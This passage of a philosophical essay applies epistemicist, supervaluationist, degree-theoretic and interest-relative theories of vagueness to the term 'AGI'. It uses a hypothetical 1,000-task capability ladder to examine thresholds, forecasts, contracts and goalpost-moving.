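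MacFarlane argues that even if a vague word had a hidden boundary that neither speaker nor listener could ever know, it would play no part in their understanding each other. Speakers want their listeners to recognise what they are claiming. Someone looking at a row of apples between 52 and 92 millimetres across can ask for "the large apple", meaning the biggest, or for "a few of the large apples". The word "large" allows both uses, and listeners usually go along. Most speakers have no exact cut-off in mind, so listeners can't be expected to recognise one.

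Jackman's solution for epistemicists is to let future use help settle what we mean now. English speakers in 1650 could not tell gold from platinum. Chemists later learned to distinguish them, so we now say that a platinum ring was never "gold", even when someone called it that in 1650. If platinum had become common before the chemistry improved, people might have decided that there were two kinds of gold. On this account, nobody can know today whether a system on rung 740 is AGI, because nothing has settled it yet. Jackman admits that we may never make words like "bald" precise, and argues only that we are committed to doing so. An awkward result for "AGI" is that a company or legislature that later won the argument over the definition would also decide who had been right in 2026.

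### Living with a boundary nobody can find

The objections about use seem to me stronger than the argument from logic, which allows us to neither assert nor deny that a borderline claim is true or false.

Epistemicists think "AGI" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, while their critics think it has no sharp boundary. Both sides agree that further research on AI systems won't reveal one, so people who have to act don't need to settle the dispute.

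People still need answers to practical questions about vague terms, such as those Endicott lists that clients ask lawyers: how little chocolate a product can contain and still be "chocolate", or how much business a company can do in a place before it has to register. He thinks these questions are sensible, but that it would be nonsense to expect exact answers where the law is vague. A company subject to a law about "AGI" would have to ask how capable a system it can build before the law applies.

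One could stipulate a threshold for AGI, such as 800 tasks. Sorensen points out that this changes the subject to something that merely sounds the same, so the choice can't be a discovery about AGI. He would judge the stipulation by its simplicity, its usefulness and how far it respects existing usage. An epistemicist would add that the threshold may misclassify some systems by the ordinary meaning of the term, though nobody could know which ones.

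The alternative is to keep the vague word and stay well away from the doubtful cases. Which side to err on depends on which mistake is worse. A regulator who wants to catch every AGI should start checking at a low rung, perhaps 500, and accept that some of the systems it inspects will not be AGI. An investor who has promised to pay only when AGI exists should wait for a system near the top of the ladder.

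## Supervaluationism and truth on every reading

Like epistemicists, supervaluationists want to keep ordinary logic, but they don't believe that vague words have hidden boundaries. They think that people who use a vague word have settled some cases and left others open, so many sharp boundaries fit the word equally well. Each of these boundaries gives an admissible reading of the word. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible reading (philosophers call this "supertrue"), false if it is false on every admissible reading, and otherwise neither.

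The best-known version of supervaluationism comes from Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), which describes vagueness as a "deficiency of meaning" that speakers can repair by a decision that extends a word's meaning without changing it. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) was the first book-length defence of supervaluationism.

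### Three verdicts on the task ladder

Suppose that an admissible reading of "AGI" can put the threshold anywhere from 500 tasks, the loose reading, to 950, the strict one.

| Statement | Loose (500) | Middle (800) | Strict (950) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system on rung 300 is AGI | False | False | False | False |
| A system on rung 600 is AGI | True | False | False | Neither |
| A system on rung 980 is AGI | True | True | True | True |
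| A system on rung 600 either is AGI or is not | True | True | True | True |
| Some rung is the lowest that counts as AGI | True | True | True | True |
| Rung 800 is the lowest that counts as AGI | False | True | False | Neither |

Unlike an epistemicist, a supervaluationist thinks there is no hidden answer about rung 600, which would explain why a complete set of test results doesn't help.

Other philosophers defend the opposite rule, subvaluationism, on which a statement is true if it is true on at least one admissible reading. "The system on rung 600 is AGI" is then both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little formal reason to prefer either rule, but the difference matters to forecasters. The enthusiast and the sceptic who each pick a reading after the deadline are in effect subvaluationists, since each needs only one reading that favours him. Under Fine's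 rule, the enthusiast was right only if some system reached rung 950, and the sceptic only if none reached rung 500. If the best system is on rung 700, neither was right.

### What stays true whatever the reading

Fine argues that the value of a longer statement can't always be calculated from the values of its parts, even if we add a third value, "undecided", to "true" and "false". His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both undecided, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and small" also joins two undecided parts, but it is undecided rather than false.

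Truth on every reading does give both, because it takes into account how the words constrain one another. No way of sharpening "pink" and "red" makes the blob a clear case of both, but some ways of sharpening "pink" and "small" do. Fine calls these constraints "penumbral connections". Some link the borderline cases of a single word. For example, if a man with thinning hair is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Others link different words, such as "pink" and "red".

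"AGI" has connections of both kinds. If system A is AGI, and system B does everything A does at least as well, then B is AGI. This is true even if A is on rung 600, because B can't be on a lower rung, so B meets any threshold that A meets. It is also true if people judge systems by breadth, reliability and autonomy but disagree about the weights, since a system that is at least as good on every dimension can't have a lower total. The inference is less safe if we know only that B does 50 more tasks than A, because A may be more reliable. Between words, no system is both AGI and narrow AI, even if it is a borderline case of each.

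Fine also argues that only his rule meets four conditions. First, ordinary logic applies once the words are fully precise. Second, making a word more precise never overturns a statement that was already true or false. Third, the words can always be made fully precise. Fourth, any undecided statement can be made true or made false by making its words more precise. Anyone who rejects the theory therefore has to reject at least one of these conditions.

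### A boundary at no particular number

The fifth row of the table seems to concede epistemicism. "Some rung is the lowest that counts as AGI" is true on every reading, so supervaluationists must assert it. Yet they think "rung 732 is the lowest" is neither true nor false, and they think the same of every other statement that names a rung between 500 and 950 as the lowest. They also reject the step premise of the sorites argument because it is false on every reading, since each reading contains one step from a system that is not AGI to one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the "ontological honesty" of asserting that there is a boundary and then adding that one doesn't mean there really is a sharp one.

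Fine replies that the number that makes the general statement true changes with the reading, and that we mistake the lack of a fixed number for the lack of any number. Keefe likewise separates the truth of "some rung is the lowest" from the truth of any instance of it. The supervaluationist can also express the claim that ordinary speakers deny, "there is a rung that is definitely the lowest", which is false if "definitely" means "on every admissible reading". An epistemicist has no comparable way to agree with ordinary speakers that the word's use has left the boundary open. Accepting the supervaluationist reply still means accepting "some rung is the lowest", which most people would reject on first hearing, and that is a real weakness.

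A similar complaint concerns "or". We normally expect an "or" statement to be true because one of its halves is, but "The system on rung 600 is AGI or it is not" is true though neither half is. Fine compares this with "John went to the bank", said of a man who went fishing. Adding "or he did not" gives a sentence that is true on both meanings of "bank", though neither half is true on both. Michael Tye objected that a statement we could disambiguate isn't true yet, and would have been true only if we had disambiguated it. A contract suggests an answer. A company that promises to pay a fee if the system is AGI, and the same fee if it is not, owes the money even if nobody has drawn the boundary.

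Epistemicists also object that supervaluationists can't fully accept the truth principle in Williamson's argument from logic. On the loose reading, a system on rung 600 is AGI, but the statement that it is AGI is not true on every reading. Keefe answers that the usual arguments for the principle assume that every statement is true or false, which is the point in dispute.

Some familiar rules of inference fail too. If "M is AGI" is true, it follows that M is definitely AGI. By the ordinary rule of contraposition, if M is not definitely AGI, it should follow that M is not AGI. The system on rung 600 is a counterexample, so a sceptic who argues "nobody can show that this is definitely AGI, so it isn't" has made a mistake. Keefe offers weaker substitutes for the rules that fail, but Weatherson points out that even "if p, then p" can't be proved with them. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism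 and good reasoning*, building on work by Delia Graff Fara, argues that such failures also occur in arguments without words like "definitely", once we judge them against background assumptions. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, prefers to change the test of a good argument so that true premises must lead to a true conclusion on each reading taken separately. By that test the step from "AGI" to "definitely AGI" is invalid, since it fails on the loose reading, and contraposition survives. His test seems better for disputes about AI, because it requires people to keep to one reading from premise to conclusion.

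David Sanford, and later Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, objected that nobody can learn what a vague word means by studying precise substitutes for it. They argued that having borderline cases is part of what "small" means, and that every precise reading loses them. Varzi replies that borderline cases belong to the whole collection of readings, so no single reading has to contain them. Fine adds that how a word could be made more precise is already part of what it means.

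### Which readings are admissible?

Supervaluationists have the most trouble with the objection from higher-order vagueness. If the readings run exactly from 500 to 950, the theory has two sharp boundaries instead of epistemicism's one, and nobody can say why a system on rung 949 should differ in status from one on rung 950.

Keefe answers that "admissible" is itself vague. Some competent speakers would accept a threshold of 960 tasks and others would not, so there is no exact set of admissible readings. Weatherson objects that however we make "admissible" precise, there will be exactly one set of admissible readings, so by Keefe's own rule that whatever is true on every reading is true, there is exactly one.

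She also has to describe the vagueness of "admissible", which she does in a richer language. That language is vague too, so it needs a still richer one, and so on without end. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness*, an article in a student journal, objects that a finite series runs out of cases. The ladder first divides into three categories, clear AGI, clear non-AGI and a borderline zone. If the two edges of that zone are blurred, each needs its own category, which makes five. The next stage has nine, and the number nearly doubles each time. At the tenth stage there are 1,025 categories for 1,001 rungs, so some must be empty, and a sharp edge reappears.

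A supervaluationist can reply that nobody makes ten such distinctions. Fine thought that our intuitions run out after the second or third order, though he found it hard to say where the process should stop. He considered treating anything that "smacks of being a borderline case" as a clear borderline case. In practice, that means claiming truth on every reading only for systems well past the threshold on the strictest reading, such as one on rung 980 but not one on rung 952.

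Fine later proposed a different approach, on which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than any single one. His change of mind counts against supervaluationism as a full account of vagueness, but much less against checking a claim on several readings before asserting it, which doesn't require believing that truth is supertruth.

### Sorting claims in a dispute

To sort a claim, the parties first agree on the loosest and strictest readings that a reasonable speaker could defend. They then check whether the claim is true on those two readings and on every reading between them. Checking only the two ends isn't enough, because a claim can be false at both and true in between. For example, "Rung 800 is the lowest that counts as AGI" is true only on the reading that sets the threshold at rung 800. If a claim is true on every reading, the speaker can assert it now. If it is true on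 only some, the speaker should name a reading before anyone argues about the evidence.

"If today's best system is AGI, a successor that does everything it does at least as well will be AGI too" is true on every reading of "AGI". So is "no chess program of the 1990s was AGI", because those programs don't meet the threshold on any reading. Jensen Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be judged until a reading is specified. Neither can a flat denial of it, unless the speaker can show that no system does even 500 of the tasks. A forecaster's probability can also differ from reading to reading.

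The method exposes arguments that change readings halfway. Suppose that the best system is on rung 600, and someone argues:

1. AGI has arrived.
2. Once AGI has arrived, governments must prepare for the end of paid work.
3. Therefore governments must prepare for the end of paid work.

Suppose also that the second premise is true only if AGI means at least 900 tasks, while the first is true only if it means 600 or fewer. Each premise is true on some admissible reading, which is why the argument can sound persuasive, but no reading makes both true.

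Supervaluationism works best after people have said which meaning of "AGI" they intend. If we instead treated the economic, psychological and learning-based meanings as further readings and required a claim to be true on all of them, few claims about present systems would pass. Two people who only needed to say what they meant would also seem deeply undecided about what the term means.

### An event that kills 60 people

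The same method applies to "catastrophe". Suppose the word has three readings, on which a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 50, 1,000 or 10,000 people, and an AI system causes an accident that kills 60. "It was a catastrophe" is true on the first reading only, so it is neither true nor false. Neither a forecaster who predicted that AI would cause a catastrophe nor a critic who predicted that it wouldn't can yet say that he was right.

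Both can still assert a good deal. They can say that the accident killed 60 people, and that if it was a catastrophe, so was an otherwise similar accident that killed 600. They can say that the accident that killed 60 was not both a catastrophe and a minor incident, even if someone could make a case for either description. They can also say that an accident that killed 20,000 people would have been a catastrophe on all three readings.

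The words "alike in other respects" are necessary because some readings may also count injuries or economic damage. On such readings, an accident with 600 deaths and little other harm may rank below one with 60 deaths and a ruined city. The two forecasters may also disagree about whether 50 deaths is an admissible threshold. If it isn't, the claim that the accident was a catastrophe is false, and the critic was right to that extent. A legislature can set a threshold for its own purposes by writing a number into a statute, but that doesn't settle what the forecasters meant.

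### Choosing a reading

Fine's distinction between extending a meaning and changing it gives a test for proposed definitions. A company that fixes AGI at 800 tasks extends the meaning by filling a gap, and everything that was true on every reading remains true. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit changes the meaning. System B might do everything system A does at least as well but earn less because its maker charges less, so A could count as AGI while B did not. This breaks the penumbral connection that if A is AGI, any system at least as capable is too. Profit is therefore not an admissible reading of "AGI", though it may be a useful trigger in a contract.

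Many thresholds pass the test, and supervaluationists have no rule for choosing among them. A system on rung 600 is AGI on 101 of the 451 whole-number thresholds from 500 to 950, but that count doesn't help, because the theory gives no reason to weight the thresholds equally. Many supervaluationists think it is useful to leave a word unsettled, because people can fill in its meaning later as their information and interests change, as judges often appear to do with vague laws. On this theory, the meaning of "AGI" doesn't settle whether a system on rung 600 counts, so a regulator judging one has to choose a threshold and defend it by what her rule is meant to prevent.

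## Degrees of truth and boundaries that depend on context

Supervaluationists say that "this is AGI" is neither true nor false of both a system that does 510 of the tasks and one that does 940, even though the second is obviously much closer to being AGI. Degree theorists think that truth comes in amounts, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true, so the claim can be truer of the second system than of the first. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, and the philosophers Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas J. J. Smith have each defended a version of this view. Other philosophers explain the blurred boundary by saying that it moves with the speaker's purposes.

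### How small losses add up

Suppose that "this system is AGI" has a degree of truth of 0 up to rung 500 of the task ladder, the loose threshold, and that its degree of truth then rises evenly to 1 at rung 950, the strict threshold. The claim is about 0.22 true of a system on rung 600, 0.44 true on rung 700 and 0.5 true on rung 725. The degree of truth of "this system is not AGI" is 1 minus that of the original claim, so it is about 0.56 on rung 700.

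A degree theorist also needs a rule for "if". The usual one comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, whose system dates from the 1920s. Marra (2013), in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*, gives it in this form, where v(p) is the degree of truth of p:

v(p → q) = min(1, 1 − v(p) + v(q))

"If p, then q" is completely true unless q is less true than p, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Take the sorites step "if a system on rung 700 is not AGI, neither is one on rung 701". Its second half is less true than its first by 1/450, so the step is about 0.998 true. The same goes for all 450 steps between rungs 500 and 950, and the other steps are completely true. Each step has hardly anything wrong with it, but 450 losses of 1/450 add up to 1, so the argument ends in a complete falsehood. Ten steps would lose only about 0.02, so the same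 reasoning introduces little error over short distances.

Degree theorists disagree about what to call the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consider the argument valid but say that its premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposed instead that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise, which makes the sorites invalid. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, has a more basic complaint. Until someone explains what a degree of truth is, she says, we have no reason to expect people to mistake "nearly true" for "completely true". (She later published as Delia Graff Fara.)

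Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, that Smith thinks "bald" is vague because whenever two men have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald must be very similar in truth. A single sharp threshold for AGI breaks this rule, since the claim that a system is AGI would jump from completely false on one rung to completely true on the next. Smith uses his own rule for "if" rather than Łukasiewicz's, and it makes a step in the middle of the ladder only about half true. He also replaces the idea that neighbouring rungs must get the same verdict with the weaker idea that their verdicts must be close.

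Smith also thought three truth values could never be enough, because no middle value can be very close to both truth and falsity. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, reply that it depends on what the middle value means. If it stands for a separate answer, "undecided", then two neighbouring rungs somewhere must still get different answers. If it marks the rungs where a competent speaker may answer either way, neighbours always allow a shared answer. For example, if rung 949 allows "yes" or "no" and rung 950 allows only "yes", a speaker can say "yes" to both. Someone reporting on AI systems could use these three labels instead of decimals, though the middle zone would still have sharper edges than the word "AGI" does.

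### Why 0.44 and not 0.45?

The most common objection is that degree theorists replace one unbelievable sharp line with infinitely many exact numbers. Marra quotes Rosanna Keefe, who asked what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. On the ladder, rung 700 gets 0.44 only because the degrees rise in a straight line from rung 500 to rung 950. A line from 450 to 970 would give 0.48.

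Cook (2002), in *Vagueness and mathematical precision*, answers that the exact numbers are artefacts of the model, which matches vague language in only some respects. Smith answers that many assignments of degrees are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. On either reply, people can say that rung 700 is more truly AGI than rung 600, but not that the claim "rung 700 is AGI" is 0.44 true. The solution to the sorites still works, because the small losses add up to 1 on any curve that climbs gradually from 0 to 1. Marra adds that logic never determines the number for a particular claim. Whoever draws the curve has to choose that number and justify it.

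### Joining claims with "and"

Smith accepts the usual rule that an "and" statement is as true as its less true half. Each half of "the system on rung 700 is AGI and the one on rung 750 is not" is 0.44 true, so the whole statement is too, although it is absurd to call the less capable system AGI but not the more capable one. By the same rule, "the system on rung 725 is AGI and is not AGI" is half true. Williams finds it implausible that anyone should half believe a contradiction.

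Łukasiewicz's logic also has a stronger "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with 0 as the minimum. It removes the absurd result but creates another, because a claim that is 0.44 true becomes completely false when joined to itself. Edgington's theory avoids both problems. As Decock and Douven (2017) describe it, degrees measure closeness to clear truth and behave like probabilities. A simple way to get such degrees is to take the share of thresholds between 500 and 950 on which a claim is true.

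| Claim | Less true half | Stronger "and" | Share of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 700 is AGI and rung 750 is not | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Rung 700 is AGI, and rung 700 is AGI | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

Only the last column has the sensible answer in both rows. Counting readings also gives a better account of the general claim that no single task ever makes the difference. The usual rule makes that claim 0.998 true, even though it is false on every reading. Counting readings has two drawbacks. The degree of truth of an "and" statement no longer follows from the degrees of its halves, a result that *Intransitivity and Vagueness* also reaches by averaging over possible situations. Someone also has to decide how much weight each reading gets.

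### Systems with different strengths

Using a single degree of truth also assumes that we can rank all systems by how well a term fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, it may be impossible to say which is redder. AI systems that differ in breadth, reliability and autonomy raise the same problem. Treating each way of weighting these qualities as another acceptable assignment of degrees helps a little, but many pairs of systems still can't be ranked.

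Even on one scale, degrees of truth lose information. Systems on rungs 960 and 990 are both AGI to degree 1, although the second does more. *These degrees go to eleven* (Cintula, Grimau and colleagues, 2022) develops a fuzzy logic meant to handle comparisons better, but the plain task count already shows which system does more.

### Scores instead of verdicts

The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, wrote in 1907 that questions about whether words like "heap" apply are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". If he was right, an evaluator asked whether a system is AGI should reply that it does 700 of the 1,000 tasks. Readers with different thresholds can each use that answer, and it changes only slightly when the system learns one more task. The count is better than a degree of truth, because "0.44 true" adds only somebody's choice of curve for converting the count into a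 degree, and readers may mistake it for a 44 per cent chance. The count still depends on which tasks were sampled, and published AGI scores have the same limitation.

Payments and duties can also vary with a score. Suppose a contract obliges a company to pay $450 million if its system is AGI, and a judge sets the threshold at 800 tasks. The whole sum could then depend on whether the system completed one particular task. If the payment instead rises evenly between 500 and 950 tasks, each extra task costs the company $1 million, and neither side has much reason to go to court over a single task. An epistemicist and a degree theorist could both accept this contract. That fits Silk's view, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, that theories of vagueness settle less in legal practice than people often think.

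Some decisions don't come in degrees. A laboratory either releases a model or withholds it, and a government either opens an inquiry or doesn't. People who make such decisions need a threshold, and they can't find one by measuring degrees of truth more finely.

### Graff's interest-relative theory

Graff thinks that "tall" means having significantly more height than is typical, and that what is significant depends on our interests. If Smith wants to make a cup of coffee, it is strange to think that one grain could determine whether he has enough, but one grain may well determine it if he wants to tip a finely balanced scale. Graff also describes a casting agent who turns an actor away from the part of Yul Brynner because he isn't bald, and the next day tells him that he is bald enough to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair. The agent compares him with men in general both times,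 but needs something different on the second day.

According to Graff, two things are "the same for present purposes" when both are live options and telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth. If two people's heights are the same in this sense, either both people are tall or neither is. Comparing a man with another who is a millimetre shorter makes their heights the same for present purposes, so "the boundary can never be where we are looking". On her view, every step of the sorites looks true because it is true while we consider it. Graff still believes that a boundary exists, and she keeps ordinary logic.

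People can draw a workable line if they don't dwell on the cases next to it. A teacher who splits her class into two basketball teams by height can truly say that the tall children are in the A league, even if the shortest of them is barely taller than the tallest child in the other team. An agency could likewise put every system that does 800 tasks or more on an "AGI list", but the line would stop working once somebody compared a system that does 799 tasks with one that does 800.

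Someone who thinks about the whole ladder at once might seem to compare every pair of neighbours, which would leave no place for a boundary. Graff replies that nobody can actively consider so many similarities together, and that in any case it is a brute fact that some amount is the least that counts as significant. Readers who rejected the epistemicist's hidden boundary will find this hard to believe too. Graff also limits her analysis to adjectives, since nouns such as "heap" have no built-in scale. Applying her theory to the noun "AGI" therefore extends it. Her treatment of "enough" is probably the nearest fit, and AGI would then be a system that is general enough for the purpose at hand.

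### How speakers switch verdicts

The philosopher Diana Raffman studied the "forced march", in which a speaker must give a verdict on every case in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she hypothesises that a speaker who switches verdict would also change her verdict on the cases she has just judged. Suppose a woman goes down the ladder from the top, says "AGI" as far as rung 780, and switches to "not AGI" at 779. If asked again about rungs 780 to 785, she would now call them "not AGI" too, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. She therefore never gives two neighbouring rungs different verdicts in the same frame of mind. Critics object that this describes how a person classifies systems, whereas the sorites is about the systems themselves, whether or not anyone classifies them.

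Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, argued against both Graff's theory and the idea that vague words change their reference with context, as "now" does. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" must refer to the same moment for both. If "AGI" worked like "now", it would have to keep one sense throughout "if that system isn't AGI then that one isn't either, and then that one isn't", so no shift of context could explain why the chain is so tempting. Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defended context-dependence against Stanley with the counterexample "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for "big" changes halfway through.

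Raffman later adopted a different theory, in which a vague word has many permissible stopping places even in a single context. A speaker considering ballerinas in 2024, starting at age 60 and going down, may stop calling them "old" at 33, 32 or 31 and a half. Every stopping place is arbitrary, so choosing a different one isn't a mistake. If "AGI" works this way, an engineer who stops at rung 800 can't accuse a colleague who stops at 790 of misusing the word. Both must still keep to one stopping place throughout an argument.

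### Cases nobody foresaw

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann named a different problem "open texture". A word can be undefined for cases that nobody imagined when its use took shape. His examples include an animal that seems to be a cat but grows to a gigantic size. Égré compares the problem to a program trained to identify plants that is given a plant for which even its best guess has a very low probability. A finer scale doesn't help with such cases because the scale doesn't cover them.

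The argument over GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is somewhat like this. The people who named AGI in 2002 had no reason to decide whether the software that keeps a machine's notes is part of the machine. A group of a thousand narrow programs that together do 960 of the tasks would raise a similar question, because the ladder doesn't define what counts as one system. More measurement can't help answer these questions, but considering why someone is asking can. An employer may not care where the system ends, whereas a scientist studying how a model learns will want to test the model alone.

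### Three people, three thresholds

On an interest-relative theory, people with different purposes may rightly use different thresholds. Égré notes that when a program sorts cases by probability, the choice of cut-off depends partly on what is at stake. Suppose the chance that a system can run a business unsupervised rises evenly from 0 on rung 500 to 1 on rung 950. A person should act once that chance, multiplied by the harm of wrongly waiting, exceeds the chance that the system can't, multiplied by the harm of wrongly acting. If wrongly waiting is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 per cent, which falls on rung 545.

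| Who decides | Which mistake is worse | Acts above a chance of | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator choosing whether to inspect | Missing a capable system, nine times | 10% | 545 tasks |
| An insurer choosing whether to raise premiums | Neither | 50% | 725 tasks |
| A scientist choosing whether to announce AGI | Announcing too soon, nine times | 90% | 905 tasks |

If the best system is on rung 850, the regulator and the insurer can treat it as AGI while the scientist declines to, and none of them is wrong. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines, and thinks that assertions constrain our plans for action as well as our picture of the world. His theory suits this case well because the three agree about the system but plan to do different things.

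The regulator and the scientist would mislead the public if they left out their purposes. When the regulator says "AGI has arrived", it means that inspections should start, but a newspaper reader may take it as the scientist's announcement. Graff calls the question of whose interests count "delicate" and mostly sets it aside, but it matters a great deal for public claims. When Jensen Huang tells a general audience that AGI has arrived, his listeners will reasonably judge the claim by their own concerns, such as their jobs, and those concerns differ from a chipmaker's.

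### Does this excuse goalpost-moving?

The casting agent changed her standard overnight because she had a new part to fill. A critic who raises his standard after a machine passes might cite her example, but if only the machine's score has changed, his purpose is the same and his threshold should be too. Wanting to win the argument is also an interest, and Graff's theory doesn't clearly rule it out as a reason for a standard to shift. But Graff describes how standards shift and doesn't give general permission to shift them. A forecast should therefore be judged by the purpose the forecaster had when he made it, even if his purpose has since changed.

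One of Graff's constraints does rule out a common abuse. In her example, two suspicious-looking men in an airport are almost the same height, and someone describing them to a friend may call both tall or neither, but can't call only one of them tall. A company breaks this rule, whatever its purposes, if a journalist compares its system on rung 760 with a rival's on rung 755 and the company says that only its own is AGI.

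The most useful safeguard is to publish a threshold's purpose together with how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who openly takes a liberty with a word for a special purpose need not defend the exact cut-off. The regulator doesn't have to explain why she chose 545 rather than 546, but she does have to defend the claim that missing a capable system is nine times as bad as a needless inspection. If she later raises her threshold to 700 tasks, where the chance is 44 per cent, she implies that missing a capable system is now only 1.25 times as bad. She can then explain why that mistake has become so much less serious, or admit that she moved the threshold for some other reason.

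## Assigning probabilities to vague claims

A person who says that there is a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 may be unsure both how much machines will be able to do by then and how much they must do to count as AGI. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, separates these doubts with the example of a witness who tells the police that a robber was short. She may be unsure of the man's height, which Lawry calls stochastic uncertainty, and unsure where "short" ends, which he calls semantic uncertainty. Measuring the man would remove only her doubt about his height.

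A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Philosophers broadly agree about what a credence in a precise claim is, but they disagree about what a credence in a vague claim is and whether people have such credences at all.

### One forecaster, several numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the best system at the end of 2030 has a 0.95 chance of meeting the loose reading of "AGI" (500 tasks on the ladder), a 0.5 chance of meeting the middle one (800) and a 0.2 chance of meeting the strict one (950). She gives these readings weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and ignores other readings for simplicity. The three thresholds divide the possible outcomes into four groups.

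| Best system at the end of 2030 | Chance | Readings it meets | Their combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below rung 500 | 0.05 | None | 0 |
| Rungs 500 to 799 | 0.45 | Loose | 0.3 |
| Rungs 800 to 949 | 0.30 | Loose and middle | 0.7 |
| Rung 950 or above | 0.20 | All three | 1 |

She can get a single figure by multiplying the chance for each reading by its weight and adding the results: 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.545. She could also report the range across the readings, from 0.2 to 0.95, or the chance that the outcome will be borderline (AGI on some readings but not others), which is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75.

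A newspaper that printed only "55 per cent" would leave out the chance of a borderline outcome and the weight given to each reading. Suppose a colleague thinks the claim has a 0.545 chance of being true on each of the three readings. His average is the same as hers, but he expects the best system either to stay below rung 500 or to pass rung 950, with no chance of a borderline outcome. The average can also change without any news about machines. If people began to use "AGI" more loosely and she moved her weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in response, her forecast would rise from 0.545 to 0.74.

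### What the weights could mean

For an epistemicist, the weights are credences about where the hidden boundary lies. The 0.545 is then an ordinary probability, except that nobody will ever find out whether the claim was true if the outcome is borderline. If the best system turns out to be on rung 700, for example, the forecaster's credence that it is AGI falls to 0.3, the weight of the loose reading, and stays there.

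Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls this position "beyond belief". He accepts that some factual questions have answers we can never learn, such as some details of a black hole's interior. But if we know everything about Joe's income and debts and still can't say whether he is rich, Field finds it incredible that we are missing a fact of that sort. An epistemicist also has trouble defending her weights, since no evidence could show her that 0.3 was too low.

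The weights make more sense as estimates of how people use the word. Lawry points out that we learn words from other people's use of them, and that no central authority tells us the correct boundaries. If 30 per cent of speakers use the loose reading, 40 per cent the middle one and 30 per cent the strict one, then 0.545 is the chance that a speaker picked at random will say at the end of 2030 that the forecast came true. A survey could check this, though the claim it tested would be as much about speakers as about machines. The chance of reaching "most people's AGI threshold", in Greg Brockman's phrase, is slightly lower, because a majority of speakers would accept a system as AGI only from rung 800, which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.5.

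A supervaluationist needs no weights and would say that "AGI by 2030" has a 0.2 chance of turning out true, a 0.05 chance of turning out false and a 0.75 chance of turning out neither.

### Smith's single number

Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the degree of truth she expects the claim to have. To calculate this, she multiplies the claim's degree of truth in each possible situation by how likely she thinks that situation is, and adds up the results. With the combined weights in the table as degrees of truth, the sum is 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 1, which is again 0.545. Smith's rule gives ordinary probabilities when nothing is vague, because every degree of truth is then 0 or 1. If a person knows all the facts, her degree of belief should equal the claim's actual degree of truth.

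Smith wants a single number because he thinks of belief as a tendency to act. A person can't have both a strong and a weak tendency to act as if a dog is dangerous. Whatever her mixture of doubts, she will do one thing, such as back away slowly or run.

Rosanna Keefe objects that Smith's sum combines a fact about the believer (how likely she thinks each situation is) with a fact about the world (how true the claim would be in that situation). Suppose Bob uses the word "tall" more generously than Cam, and both know Tek's exact height. Bob is more inclined to call Tek tall, so it is natural to say that he believes more strongly that Tek is tall. But Smith's rule requires both to believe it to exactly the degree to which it is true. Similarly, two engineers who know that a system is on rung 700 of the ladder would both have to believe to degree 0.3 that it is AGI, even if one uses the term more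 loosely.

Smith's defenders can reply that ordinary probability theory also relies on facts about the world, because a claim is simply true or false in each possible situation. Keefe answers that the believer still judges how likely each situation is in the ordinary calculation, whereas under Smith's rule her judgement plays no part once the facts are known. Smith could perhaps let people be unsure how true a claim is, so that the two engineers differ over whether rung 700 deserves 0.3 or 0.5. That would allow for Bob and Cam, but belief would then no longer equal the degree of truth even when all the measurable facts are known.

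Keefe also doubts that people's actions reveal one number. Adapting an example from Dorothy Edgington, she imagines someone who wants coffee and is offered drinks that range from tea to coffee. He may refuse everything in the middle rather than become gradually keener as the drinks get closer to coffee. If someone wanted a thing "the taller the better", we could explain his choices by his beliefs about height, without using the word "tall". Keefe concludes that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to tell us what to believe about borderline cases. Sometimes we half believe that the word applies, and sometimes we would rather say "AGI-ish" or decline to answer.

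Williams finds a tension within Smith's theory. If we know a claim is half true, then under Smith's rule for belief our credence in "it is so or it is not so" should be 0.5. But that sentence is a logical truth in Smith's logic, and we normally think we should be certain of logical truths. Williams prefers to set a claim's degree of truth by the share of readings on which it is true. The forecaster's average then behaves like any other probability, so her credence that the best system either is or is not AGI is 1.

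### Schiffer's second kind of belief

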